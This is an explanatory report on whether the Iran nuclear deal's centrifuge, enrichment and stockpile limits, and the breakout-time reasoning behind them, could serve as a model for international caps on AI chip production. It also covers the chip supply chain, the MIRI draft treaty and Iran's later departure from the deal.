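# The Iran nuclear deal's centrifuge limits as a model for capping AI chip production

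## What did the Iran deal limit, and what would a cap on chip factories limit?

Iran reached the nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, on 14 July 2015 with the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its production of enriched uranium, which fuels most power reactors and, in a purer form, nuclear bombs. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions tied to its nuclear programme. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked that Iran kept to the limits. The negotiators set the limits so that Iran, if it broke the deal, would need about a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Specialists call this interval the breakout time.

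Some writers on AI governance want governments to agree on similar limits for chip production. The most capable AI systems need very large numbers of specialised chips, and a small group of factories makes nearly all of them, so a treaty could in principle cap how many those factories make. The Iran deal is an obvious starting point for designing such a treaty because it set numerical limits on centrifuges as well as on the enriched uranium they produced.

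The parties to the deal said in its general provisions that the measures should not count as precedents for any other state (United States Institute of Peace, *The Final Deal*, 2015). The Carnegie Endowment (2016), a foreign-policy research institute, nevertheless thought the deal offered a model for keeping a state's nuclear fuel work in proportion to its civilian needs.

### How enrichment works

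Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ slightly in weight. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction that reactors and bombs depend on. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235. Since the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, an enrichment plant has to separate them by their small difference in weight.

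Iran enriches uranium with gas centrifuges. A conversion plant first turns the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when gently heated. The gas flows into a tall, thin cylinder called the rotor, which spins at very high speed. Heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving slightly more uranium-235 in the gas near the axis, and separate pipes draw off the richer and poorer gas. A single centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect many of them into a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer gas on to the next. Under the deal, Iran's main plant at Natanz could run 30 cascades of roughly 170 centrifuges each.

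The separative work unit (SWU) measures the work that a centrifuge or a plant performs. It accounts for both the quantity of uranium and how far the plant enriches it, so it can be used to compare plants that have different machines. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, delivers few SWU a year. The later models (IR-2m, IR-4, IR-6, IR-8) are more powerful, so a plant that used them would need fewer machines for the same output.

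Power reactors typically need uranium enriched to 3.67%, as the Carnegie Endowment explains, and weapons need about 90%. Under the deal's technical annex, uranium counts as "highly enriched" at 20% or more. Iran had a civilian reason to enrich almost that far, since a research reactor in Tehran runs on fuel enriched to 19.75%.

These percentages understate how close reactor fuel is to weapons-grade uranium. In a sample of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. A perfect process that kept all 7 would have to remove about 809 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 3.67%, another 156 to reach 20%, and only 27 more to reach 90%. Real plants lose some uranium-235 in their waste, and the effort is not strictly proportional to the atoms removed, but the comparison is roughly right. A state that holds reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment work for a bomb, and at 20% it has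 done nearly all of it. This is why the negotiators cared about stocks of uranium that could not be used in a weapon without further enrichment.

### What the deal limited

The numbers are in *Annex I*, the technical annex, which the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) published. The periods run from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, unless otherwise stated in the annex.

| Subject | Limit | Length |
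|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 5,060 IR-1s in no more than 30 cascades | 10 years |
| Centrifuges kept at Fordow, an underground site | 1,044 IR-1s, with no uranium on the site | 15 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other forms | 15 years |
| Tests of advanced centrifuges with uranium | Only the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8, singly or in small numbers; up to 30 IR-6s and 30 IR-8s from eight and a half years on; no build-up of enriched uranium | 10 years |
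| New centrifuge designs | Computer modelling free; prototypes for mechanical testing only with approval from the Joint Commission, the body of the deal's parties | 10 years |
| Centrifuge components | IAEA inventory and surveillance of all rotor tubes and bellows, and of the machines that make them | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | IAEA monitoring of all that Iran produced or acquired | 25 years |

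Summaries of the deal often combine the centrifuges at Fordow with those at Natanz. A fact sheet from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2016) gives a limit of 6,104 operating centrifuges, which is the sum of the two sites. The deal allowed only the 5,060 at Natanz to enrich uranium. Of the six cascades at Fordow, four were to stand idle and two were to switch to producing stable isotopes, a non-nuclear product. To meet the limits, Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, about two thirds of its total, and cut its uranium stock from about 10,000 kg to the permitted 300 kg.

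Each limit covered a gap that the others left. If the deal had capped only centrifuges, Iran could have run them for years and stockpiled reactor-grade uranium, so that most of the enrichment needed for a bomb was already done. With a cap only on the stockpile, it could have built an enrichment plant so large that it hardly needed a stockpile. The deal also restricted testing because Iran could otherwise have replaced its centrifuges with much better ones without exceeding the cap on their number. Monitoring components and ore made it harder to equip and supply a secret plant elsewhere, and was to continue for years after the cap on centrifuges ended.

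The table describes the deal as written. In practice Iran dropped its commitments step by step from May 2019 and stopped implementing them altogether in February 2021, according to an IAEA report that Ford (2025) quotes.

### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip is a processor designed mainly to train or run AI models. Most companies that design these chips do not manufacture them. Nvidia is by far the largest designer, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) assumes it accounts for about 80% of world output. AMD is its main direct competitor, while Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei design chips for their own services (*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, 2026).

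Chipmaking begins with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. In a chip factory, or fab, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography tool projects the pattern of one circuit layer onto it. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface, deposit new material and polish the result, and then the wafer goes back for its next layer. The full sequence can exceed a thousand steps. It takes about 12 weeks on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to 2021 industry figures that *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) reproduces.

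The lithography tool largely determines how fine a chip's circuits can be. Tools that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light make the finest patterns, followed by immersion tools, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and a film of water. The industry sorts its processes into generations called nodes, with names such as "5 nanometre" and "3 nanometre". Each new node packs more transistors into the same area, but the names no longer correspond to any real measurement. According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, a fab needs EUV tools for nodes of 5 nanometres and below, and manufacturers use those nodes to make the AI processors for cloud data centres.

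A finished wafer holds many copies of the processor, each of which must be packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to become a usable AI chip. HBM comes in stacks made at separate fabs. A packaging plant mounts the processor and several HBM stacks close together on a shared base. After testing, the packaged chips go to assemblers, who build them into servers.

Very few firms can do the hardest of these steps, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies the main ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV tools. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, fabricates almost all advanced processors and has no rival of similar scale in the advanced packaging that AI chips require. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Tung (2026), Taiwan's representative in Singapore, puts the island's share of the world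 market for all contract chipmaking at more than 78% in *Taiwan at the Core*, a book he updated in June 2026.

How concentrated the industry looks depends on which manufacturing processes are counted. Fab capacity is usually measured in wafer starts, the number of wafers that enter production each month. The OECD finds that Taiwan has the most capacity for processors below 20 nanometres, with 1.55 million wafer starts a month, followed by the United States with 0.84 million and China with 0.39 million. (The OECD counts in 8-inch wafers. Many advanced fabs use 12-inch wafers, each worth a little over two of the smaller ones.) Its database, which runs to September 2025, contains 48 fabs that can make these processors. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites fewer than two dozen facilities below 14 nanometres in 2023. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An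 International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that most AI chips come from TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes, which probably only two or three plants support. They add that China has an emerging supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips. A cap that covered two or three plants would be easier to police than one that covered 48, but it would leave out more chip production.

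### Why anyone proposes a production cap

The case for capping chip production is that computing power is the easiest ingredient of AI to control, because chips are physical objects that can be counted, while algorithms and data are information that can be copied. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers a legal limit on the amount of AI computing power that industry may produce each year. This would limit how much computing power developers could use and slow the growth of that maximum, which might give safety research time to catch up.

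The same work lists several drawbacks of a quota. It would raise prices, hurt buyers who already struggle to afford chips, and probably turn powerful manufacturers against it. It would also discourage investment in new fabs, so output could not recover quickly if governments later changed their minds, and it would give governments no say over who got the chips. The work suggests an alternative called a "compute reserve", in which a public body buys up most advanced chips and releases them gradually. That would keep the incentive to build fabs. Spare fabs are useful if the goal is to adjust the pace of AI, but they are a risk if the worry is that a country will abandon an agreement and start producing at full speed.

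A second argument, from *The Closing Window* (2026), is that authorities could track new production considerably more easily than chips already sold and scattered among owners, because so few fabs are involved. Inspectors could check that each fab made no more than an agreed number of chips, which is one of the measures listed in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025).

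Even so, production caps appear in only two of the eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, while tracking of new chips appears in six. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes production quotas in a wider scheme for pausing large training runs, with supply chain audits to verify the quotas. The other proposal with caps, the draft by Scher and colleagues, is the one that connects a cap to breakout.

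### The MIRI draft and its Article VI(7)

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop development of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks) until someone can show how to build it safely. Their draft agreement, from November 2025, is designed for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban the largest training runs, require owners to place all but the smallest groups of AI chips in declared and monitored facilities, and restrict some kinds of research.

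Under Article VI, monitors would track every new AI chip from the fabrication of its processor and memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, to its installation in a declared facility. Paragraph 7 allows the agreement's Executive Council to limit the total number of AI chips made each year. The stated aim is to prevent a build-up of excess production capacity "that could enable rapid breakout from the Agreement". The limits should leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses, while preventing a stockpile that would shorten a country's path to superintelligence after it withdrew.

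The draft presumes approval for sales of chips between members but requires the Executive Council's consensus for each transfer of the equipment that makes AI chips. According to the notes to the article, an AI chip lasts only a few years, while a fab can produce chips for many. The stricter rule for equipment addresses the concern that a country could join the agreement, build up a chip industry under its protection, and then leave.

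Paragraph 7 contains no number comparable to the Iran deal's limit of 5,060 centrifuges, and no method for reaching one. It allows the Council to set a limit but doesn't require one. The Council begins with the United States and China as its only members and acts by consensus, so either could block a limit. The Iran deal restricted installed machines, whereas a limit under paragraph 7 would apply to annual output, even though the aim is to hold down capacity. A fab that runs at half speed to comply still has all its tools, and its owner can return to full speed after leaving the agreement. An output limit would restrain capacity only indirectly, by making new fabs a poor investment.

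The draft mostly leans towards letting production continue under supervision. Fabs would have to stop making AI chips only where tracking was impossible or not yet in place, and could resume once tracking was in place. Scher and colleagues also consider closing the supply chain and destroying existing chips. They accept that this would greatly lengthen breakout time, perhaps to a decade or more, since a country would first have to rebuild the industry. But they doubt that the gain justifies losing the benefits of AI chips, because they are confident that monitoring can work. Their scheme therefore relies mainly on monitoring how people use chips, with the cap as a supplement.

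### Which part of chipmaking corresponds to a centrifuge?

AI is often compared to nuclear technology, but the comparisons differ on which part of AI development corresponds to uranium enrichment. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares training an AI model to enriching uranium, an AI chip to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also compares training to enrichment. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) instead compares chips to enriched uranium and chip manufacturing to enrichment.

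Both versions are defensible because a chip, unlike uranium, is both the product of one process and the machine that carries out the next. In the first version, a limit modelled on the Iran deal would apply to chips installed in data centres. A cap on fabs depends on the second version, in which the fab corresponds to the enrichment plant. Brundage is one of the few writers to connect Iran itself with the control of AI hardware. *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* is mainly about whether inspectors could keep track of large data centres, which is closer to the first version.

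On the second version, four parts of the Iran deal have plausible counterparts in chipmaking, though published support for them is thin. Ansari suggests that governments could restrict access to advanced lithography as they restrict access to enrichment technology. He calls the parallel imperfect and says that Baker and Vermeer, who wrote about nuclear comparisons earlier, do not draw it.

| Iran deal | Chip production | Who makes the pairing |
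|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Lithography tool | Ansari, for access to the technology in general; a ceiling on the number of tools is an extension of his point |
| SWU | Wafer starts | No known source; inferred from what the two units measure |
| Stock of enriched uranium | Stock of AI chips | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
| Advanced centrifuge | Next node | No known source; inferred, though Scher and colleagues would restrict research on chip fabrication |

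None of the four fits exactly. Uranium centrifuges together do the whole job of enrichment, whereas a lithography tool performs one type of step among many and also prints processors for phones and laptops. A separative work unit (SWU) represents the same amount of enrichment work whichever centrifuge performs it, but a wafer made on a 3-nanometre process can carry far more computing power than one made on a 28-nanometre process, so a count of wafer starts would have to specify the node. The next node would be harder to define than a new centrifuge, because the negotiators in 2015 could list Iran's centrifuges by model, while chipmakers improve each process continually and choose its name themselves.

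The most important difference may be in existing stocks. Uranium enriched to 3.67% has to go back through the centrifuges before it can be used in a weapon, and the deal measured that delay. An AI chip is ready for use when it leaves the factory. Iran got rid of 98% of its enriched uranium before the deal took effect, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A cap on chip production would leave existing chips in place, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide.

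## How did a one-year breakout time become 5,060 centrifuges and 300 kilograms?

The US negotiators started with a one-year breakout time and worked back to the number of centrifuges. They were told to seek a breakout time of one year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to a former official of the US National Nuclear Security Administration in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). Before the deal took effect, the US government estimated the breakout time at two to three months, according to *Parsing the Iran Deal* (Perkovich, Hibbs and colleagues, 2015).

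Most estimates define one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium as the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. They leave out plutonium, the other bomb material, because Iran had not finished the reactor that would have produced it.

### Why a year?

The year was meant to leave time for a response. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director-general of the IAEA, splits breakout time into detection time and action time. If Iran did not try to hide a violation, he expected inspectors to notice it within about two weeks and the agency's board to act a week or two later. If Iran did hide it, detection would take much longer because inspectors would depend on environmental samples, which take at least two months to analyse. A second set to confirm the result would take about another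 month.

Governments would also need time. According to Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb*, months could pass before the US director of national intelligence felt confident enough to take a case to the president. Perkovich and colleagues describe the deal's dispute procedure as 15 days in the Joint Commission, 15 more among foreign ministers, then 30 at the UN Security Council before sanctions returned. A three-month breakout could be over before all these steps were complete. Ariel Levite, a former Israeli atomic energy official, later wrote in *Can a Credible Nuclear Breakout Time With Iran Be Restored?* (2021) that a year would have given diplomacy an adequate chance, but three months probably would not.

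None of these periods adds up to exactly twelve months, and the year looks more like a round number with some margin built in than the result of a calculation. Some critics doubted that the margin was large enough. Heinonen, for example, thought concealment might leave governments only three or four months to act. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* uses a different standard and treats a breakout time of about four weeks as the point at which Iran would have a nuclear weapons capability.

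### The calculation

Engineers call the uranium that enters a plant the feed, the richer output the product and the poorer output the tails. No uranium disappears on the way, so the feed (F) must equal the product (P) plus the tails (T), and the same holds for the uranium-235 they contain. Write x for the share of uranium-235 in each stream. The feed needed per kilogram of product is then

F/P = (x_P − x_T) / (x_F − x_T)

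To get from quantities of uranium to the work of separating it, engineers use a value function:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. The separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F)

The calculation needs an assumption about the concentration of uranium-235 in the tails. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, which introduces a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin, gives 0.3% to 0.4% as typical. This example uses 0.4%. The values of V are 1.758 for 90% uranium, 3.028 for 3.67%, 4.869 for natural uranium (0.711%) and 5.473 for the tails.

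Iran would begin with its permitted 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which is about two thirds uranium by weight and so contains roughly 203 kg of uranium. Each kilogram of 90% product takes 27.4 kg of this uranium as feed and leaves 26.4 kg of tails. The separative work per kilogram of product is 1.758 + (26.4 × 5.473) − (27.4 × 3.028), or about 63 SWU, which matches Garwin's figure. The whole stock would therefore yield 7.4 kg of weapons-grade uranium, a little over a quarter of the 27.8 kg that contains a significant quantity, and enriching it would take about 470 SWU.

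Most of the enrichment work goes into the other 20.4 kg, which has to come from natural uranium. Each kilogram takes 288 kg of feed and 170 SWU, so the 20.4 kg needs nearly six tonnes of natural uranium and about 3,470 SWU. This brings the total to roughly 3,940 SWU.

If each IR-1 delivers 0.9 SWU a year, a plant with 5,060 of them delivers about 4,550 SWU a year. At that rate, producing 3,940 SWU takes 0.87 of a year, or a little over ten months.

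Small changes in the assumptions change the estimated breakout time. Some analysts count 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90% as a bomb's worth, rather than 25 kg of uranium-235. That lowers the work required to about 3,470 SWU and the time to nine months. Keeping the original definition but assuming tails of 0.3% instead of 0.4% raises the work to about 4,400 SWU and the time to between eleven and twelve months.

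The formula also describes an ideal cascade, and Iran's were far from ideal. *Uranium*, a chapter of a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, bases the one-year estimate on the observed output of the IR-1, which was several times below its theoretical capacity, and on the layout of the cascades at Natanz, which was not suited to producing highly enriched uranium. The deal preserved that layout. The annex that the EEAS published requires Iran to keep the cascades at Natanz "in their current configurations". This requirement probably also explains why the limit is 5,060 rather than a round number, since 30 of the existing cascades would contain that many machines.

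Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short* uses a cruder model that includes some of these practical details. Iran first builds up 1,000 kg of 3.67% uranium, then enriches it to 90% in a single step, leaving tails of 1.5%. It starts with 300 kg and 5,000 SWU of capacity, and adds two cascades of the same machines each month. The first stage takes seven months and the second just under two. Rearranging the cascades for the second stage would take more time, bringing the total closer to a year.

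The US government's method is classified. Albright, a physicist by training who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, told the Senate in June 2015 that he understood from US officials that it resembled his own (Albright (2015), in *Evaluating Key Components of a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*). The government may also have had better data than outsiders. *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020) cites a 2015 New York Times report that the United States tested its assumptions on its own cascade of IR-1s.

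### Why the deal had to limit all three

Defense One compares the inputs to sliders because negotiators could raise one, lower another and keep the same breakout time. By the formula, Iran could have run about 6,080 IR-1s with no stockpile, or only about 2,700 with 1,000 kg, and in either case needed a little over ten months. The limits of 5,060 centrifuges and 300 kg were therefore one of many combinations that could have met the one-year target.

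The negotiators could not leave any input to the formula uncapped. In the table below, the first row shows the deal's limits, and each later row changes one input. The breakout times are calculated from the formula and are not published estimates.

| Stock of 3.67% uranium hexafluoride | IR-1s or other machines | SWU per machine a year | Time for one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kg | 5,060 | 0.9 | 10.4 months |
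| None | 5,060 | 0.9 | 12.5 months |
| 1,000 kg | 5,060 | 0.9 | 5.5 months |
| 1,700 kg, with tails of 1.5% | 5,060 | 0.9 | 2.9 months |
| 300 kg | 9,000 | 0.9 | 5.8 months |
| 300 kg | 18,500 | 0.9 | 2.8 months |
| 300 kg | 5,060 | 0.66 | 14.2 months |
| 300 kg | 5,060 | 1.3 | 7.2 months |
| 300 kg | 5,060 | 5 | 1.9 months |

Before the deal, Iran had several times 1,700 kg of low-enriched uranium and nearly 18,500 installed IR-1 centrifuges. Heinonen rated Iran's IR-2m centrifuge at 5 SWU a year. If the deal had left just one of the three inputs (the uranium stockpile, the number of centrifuges or the output per centrifuge) at that level, breakout time would have stayed at two or three months, however strictly the deal limited the other two.

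The fourth row also shows why a large stock of reactor-grade uranium can reduce the enrichment work needed per kilogram of product. A state with plenty of feed can leave more uranium-235 in the tails. If Iran's tails contained 1.5% uranium-235, it would need more feed but only about 40 SWU per kilogram of product, instead of 63.

The enrichment level has an even stronger effect. Producing a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium from 19.75% material takes under 18 SWU. About 190 kg of hexafluoride at that level would be enough for a bomb, and 5,060 IR-1s could enrich it to weapons grade in about six weeks. Iran held roughly that much before the interim agreement of 2013, under which it diluted the material or converted it to other forms.

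Iran would also reach the stockpile limit quickly. Albright (2015), in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, told the Senate in August that about 5,000 IR-1s produce some 100 kg of low-enriched hexafluoride a month, so Iran would make a third of its allowance every month. It would have to keep diluting the uranium, sending it abroad or pausing production.

Better machines eventually weaken the other limits too. Strategic Simplicity repeats the calculation using the installation pace the IAEA reported in 2025, about six cascades a month, and machines that deliver 6 SWU each. The deal's limits would then give a breakout time of four to five months. Even if Iran started with no centrifuges and no enriched uranium, it would need only six or seven months. These estimates assume that Iran already has the machines or can make them that fast, which is uncertain after the damage to its centrifuge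 factories.

### Rival estimates

Albright's group broadly confirmed the official one-year figure. It calculated a mean breakout time of 12 to 14 months, and a minimum of 11 to 12, for about 6,000 IR-1s with 300 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride and no usable uranium enriched to near 20%. The ideal formula gives less than nine months for that many machines, so the group evidently allowed for substantial losses. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, by Albright and Burkhard, explains that the group's later breakout calculator adjusts ideal-cascade results using findings from several years of computer work.

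Albright disagreed with the US government about the uranium enriched to near 20% that Iran still held, about 228 kg in June 2015, as oxide powder, scrap and reactor fuel. US officials left this uranium out of their calculations once Iran had mixed it with aluminium to make fuel, apparently because they thought recovery would take too long to help with a first bomb. Albright pointed to Iraq, which took about four months in 1990–91 to set up equipment for recovering highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel, and would have needed another six months to test it and extract the material. He thought Iran could install such equipment secretly before it broke out. By his estimate, 50 kg of recovered hexafluoride would lower the mean breakout time to 10 or 11 months. If Iran had also built up more than 1,000 kg of low-enriched hexafluoride, breakout could take less than six months.

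The IR-1's output was also disputed. The United States assumed 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year and Iran 0.66, according to Heinonen and Simon Henderson in the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*. But in 2014 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation had said that the machines yielded "less than 2 SWUs" in practice. Heinonen and Henderson took him to be counting kilograms of uranium hexafluoride. In the usual unit, his figure would be about 1.3 SWU, which would reduce breakout time to seven or eight months. They wanted the deal to cap total capacity at 5,000 SWU a year as well as limit the number of machines.

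The deal partly did this. According to *Uranium*, it required Iran and the IAEA to agree on a way to measure performance, so that a significantly better IR-1 would count as a breach of the cap. Iran's confidential long-term plan rated the IR-1 at roughly 1 SWU, which supports the American assumption over both Iranian figures. *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2016) disclosed the plan and estimated that breakout time would fall to seven months if Iran brought its stored IR-2ms back into use.

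The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* also arrives at twelve months for 5,060 machines, but from different inputs. It assumes only 0.79 SWU per machine, but a smaller bomb, with 16 kg of weapons-grade uranium in the finished core and a fifth of the material lost in processing. It also assumes that Iran starts with only natural uranium. If Iran used its 300 kg first, the other assumptions would give between nine and ten months.

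Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas made the most pessimistic estimate, about three months, in the New York Times in June 2015. He assumed that Iran would bring about 14,000 stored centrifuges back into use, could keep large amounts of enriched uranium in solid form and turn it back into gas within weeks, and could build a bomb with about half the uranium in the official estimate.

Two replies to Kuperman argued that reinstalling the centrifuges would take time and that inspectors would notice at once: Graham Allison and Gary Samore's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*, from the Belfer Center, and a former US official's *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, from Brookings. The final text of the deal contradicted Kuperman on solid uranium, because its 300 kg limit covers other chemical forms as well as gas, except for finished reactor fuel.

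His point about how much uranium a bomb needs is harder to dismiss. He cited a 1995 study which found that 29 pounds of weapons-grade uranium, about 13 kg, could produce an explosion approaching that at Hiroshima even with low technical skill. With that amount in the formula and everything else at the deal's limits, breakout takes less than four months. Allison and Samore replied that a first bomb would probably need more material than an expert's design. The Brookings article adds that a state taking such a risk would want to be sure the weapon worked. These are reasonable arguments about what Iran would choose to do, but they do not show that it could not use less, and the one-year figure depends on them more than its supporters usually made clear.

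### What the measure leaves out

Breakout time describes what Iran could do at plants that inspectors already watch. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, the US intelligence community thought that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it was more likely to use secret plants, a route specialists call a "sneak-out". A speaker at a Carnegie Endowment (2015) event found the longer breakout time very useful but worried most about a sneak-out, because Iran had broken IAEA rules by failing to declare three of its four enrichment plants.

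The deal's defenders can reply that its limits would also slow down a secret plant. Albright thought Iran could hide a plant with at most a few hundred advanced centrifuges. With 300 centrifuges, each delivering 5 SWU a year, and a large stock of reactor-grade uranium diverted from Natanz, a secret plant could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about nine months. With only 300 kg to divert, it would need more than two and a half years, and with natural uranium alone, more than three. The reply works only if Iran has no larger hidden plant and no hidden stock. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have to look for these, because a breakout-time estimate can't reveal them.

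Breakout time also excludes the work of building a weapon. After enrichment, Iran would have to convert the gas, make a metal core, assemble the device and fit it to a missile. Former US officials have estimated that this would take about a year, while a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 put it at two, according to the Arms Control Association. Treating breakout time as the time to a usable bomb therefore makes the danger seem closer than it is. One reason to leave out the later steps is that weapons work is easier to hide and its progress harder to measure, whereas inspectors can weigh uranium and count centrifuges. Another is that Iran could do much of the weapons work beforehand, so that the uranium would be the last thing it needed.

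A state is also unlikely to want only one bomb. The Brookings article says that a single crude device would make a state a target for attack without giving it a reliable deterrent. Levite describes a document from the Iranian archive that Israeli agents stole in 2018, which records a decision to build five weapons at first. By the same formula, producing material for five would take about five years under the deal's limits. That figure makes a stronger case for the deal than the one-year figure does, but a government deciding whether to intervene would be unlikely to wait until Iran had enough material for a fifth weapon.

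The hardest objection is that a year of warning is useful only if governments act on it. Perkovich and colleagues expected their willingness to do so to depend on political, economic and security circumstances at the time. An open dash for a bomb would at least force a decision. Heinonen was more concerned about what he called "creep-out", in which Iran gradually exceeds a limit without any dramatic step. He noted that Iran's stock of low-enriched gas had stayed above the agreed level throughout the interim deal. Albright calculated that a few hundred kilograms over the 300 kg limit would bring breakout time to about twelve months or just below, and he saw little immediate penalty for going over.

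Breakout time also doesn't measure intentions. By June 2020 Iran had exceeded several of the deal's limits, and estimates of its breakout time had fallen to three to six months. Yet Iran told the IAEA about its steps in advance, and the US State Department judged that it was not working on a weapon. The Arms Control Association, which supported the deal, concluded that governments needed a strategy to influence Iran's decisions as well as limits on its capacity.

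## Did Iran keep to the limits, and why did they end?

Iran kept to its limits on centrifuges, enrichment level and uranium stock from January 2016 until mid-2019, more than a year after the United States left the deal. It then broke them one after another. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants, Iran had enough near-weapons-grade uranium for about ten bombs. Inspectors have not been able to check that uranium since.

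### The years of compliance

Iran had to shrink its programme before it received any sanctions relief. It removed about 10,000 IR-1s and 1,000 IR-2ms from the halls at Natanz and about 2,000 IR-1s from Fordow, and stored them under IAEA monitoring (Chin and Lincy, 2017, *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*). It sent much of its enriched uranium abroad in return for natural uranium. It also removed the core of the unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium, and filled it with concrete. The IAEA confirmed on 16 January 2016 that Iran had done all this, and the first round of sanctions relief followed the same day.

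An exemption helped Iran meet the 300 kg limit in time. The other parties let it exclude enriched uranium in waste and laboratory contamination from the count. Uranium in that form is hard to recover, so the exemption probably made little difference to breakout time, but it made the limit slightly looser than written.

For the next three years the IAEA regularly reported that Iran was within its limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium. US law required the president to certify Iran's compliance every 90 days, and the Trump administration at first did so. After two years Chin and Lincy judged that Iran was "largely adhering" to the nuclear restrictions, though it pushed against some and exceeded others. But they thought the transparency promised by the deal had not materialised.

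The clearest overruns concerned heavy water, which is used in some reactors that are well suited to making plutonium. Iran twice exceeded 130 tonnes, each time by less than a tonne, and then disputed that 130 tonnes was a limit. It had room to argue this because the technical annex presented the figure as an estimate of Iran's needs and required Iran to offer any excess for export. The excess had no immediate military use, because Iran had no working heavy-water reactor. But the dispute shows the advantage of a plain count, such as 5,060 centrifuges, over a limit that depends on an estimate of what a country needs.

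### Why the United States left

President Trump's main stated objection was that the limits would expire. In October 2017 he told his officials to work with Congress and US allies on the deal's flaws, including these "sunset" clauses. Christopher Ford and Brian Hook, both then at the State Department, led the talks with Britain, France and Germany, and proposed making the twelve-month breakout time permanent. Under their proposal, if Iran ever built enough capacity to bring the breakout time below twelve months, the Europeans would join the United States in imposing severe sanctions.

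The Europeans refused. They didn't want Iran's breakout time to shrink either, but the deal allowed Iran to expand enrichment after some years, and punishing it for doing so would have broken the deal. Around the same time, Israel briefed American officials on the nuclear weapons archive it had stolen from Iran. In May 2018 Trump announced that the United States was withdrawing.

Ford himself said that Iran's breakout time was still about twelve months. The United States therefore left while the limits were working as its negotiators had intended. Its complaints also went well beyond enrichment. Only three of the twelve demands that Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, set out for a new agreement dealt directly with nuclear work and inspections. The rest covered missiles, detained Americans and Iran's support for armed groups across the Middle East.

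The American withdrawal took away most of what Iran had gained from the deal. Iran's central bank had reported economic growth of 12.5% in 2016–17, after a contraction of nearly 6% over 2014–15. Ford cites a count of over 1,500 new American sanctions by 2021, some on foreign firms and people that traded with Iran. European governments set up a trading channel called INSTEX that avoided the dollar, but few European companies were willing to risk their access to the American financial system. INSTEX completed one transaction before its owners closed it.

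### How Iran broke the limits

Iran stayed within the main limits for a year after the American withdrawal. The IAEA dates the start of Iran's gradual retreat from the deal to 8 May 2019. In July Iran exceeded the deal's 300 kg limit on enriched uranium and then its 3.67% limit on enrichment. In the autumn it dropped the restrictions on centrifuge research and resumed enrichment at Fordow, and in January 2020 it said it would no longer observe any limit on the number of centrifuges. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. It also ended the extra inspections it had accepted under the deal, and in June 2022 it removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment.

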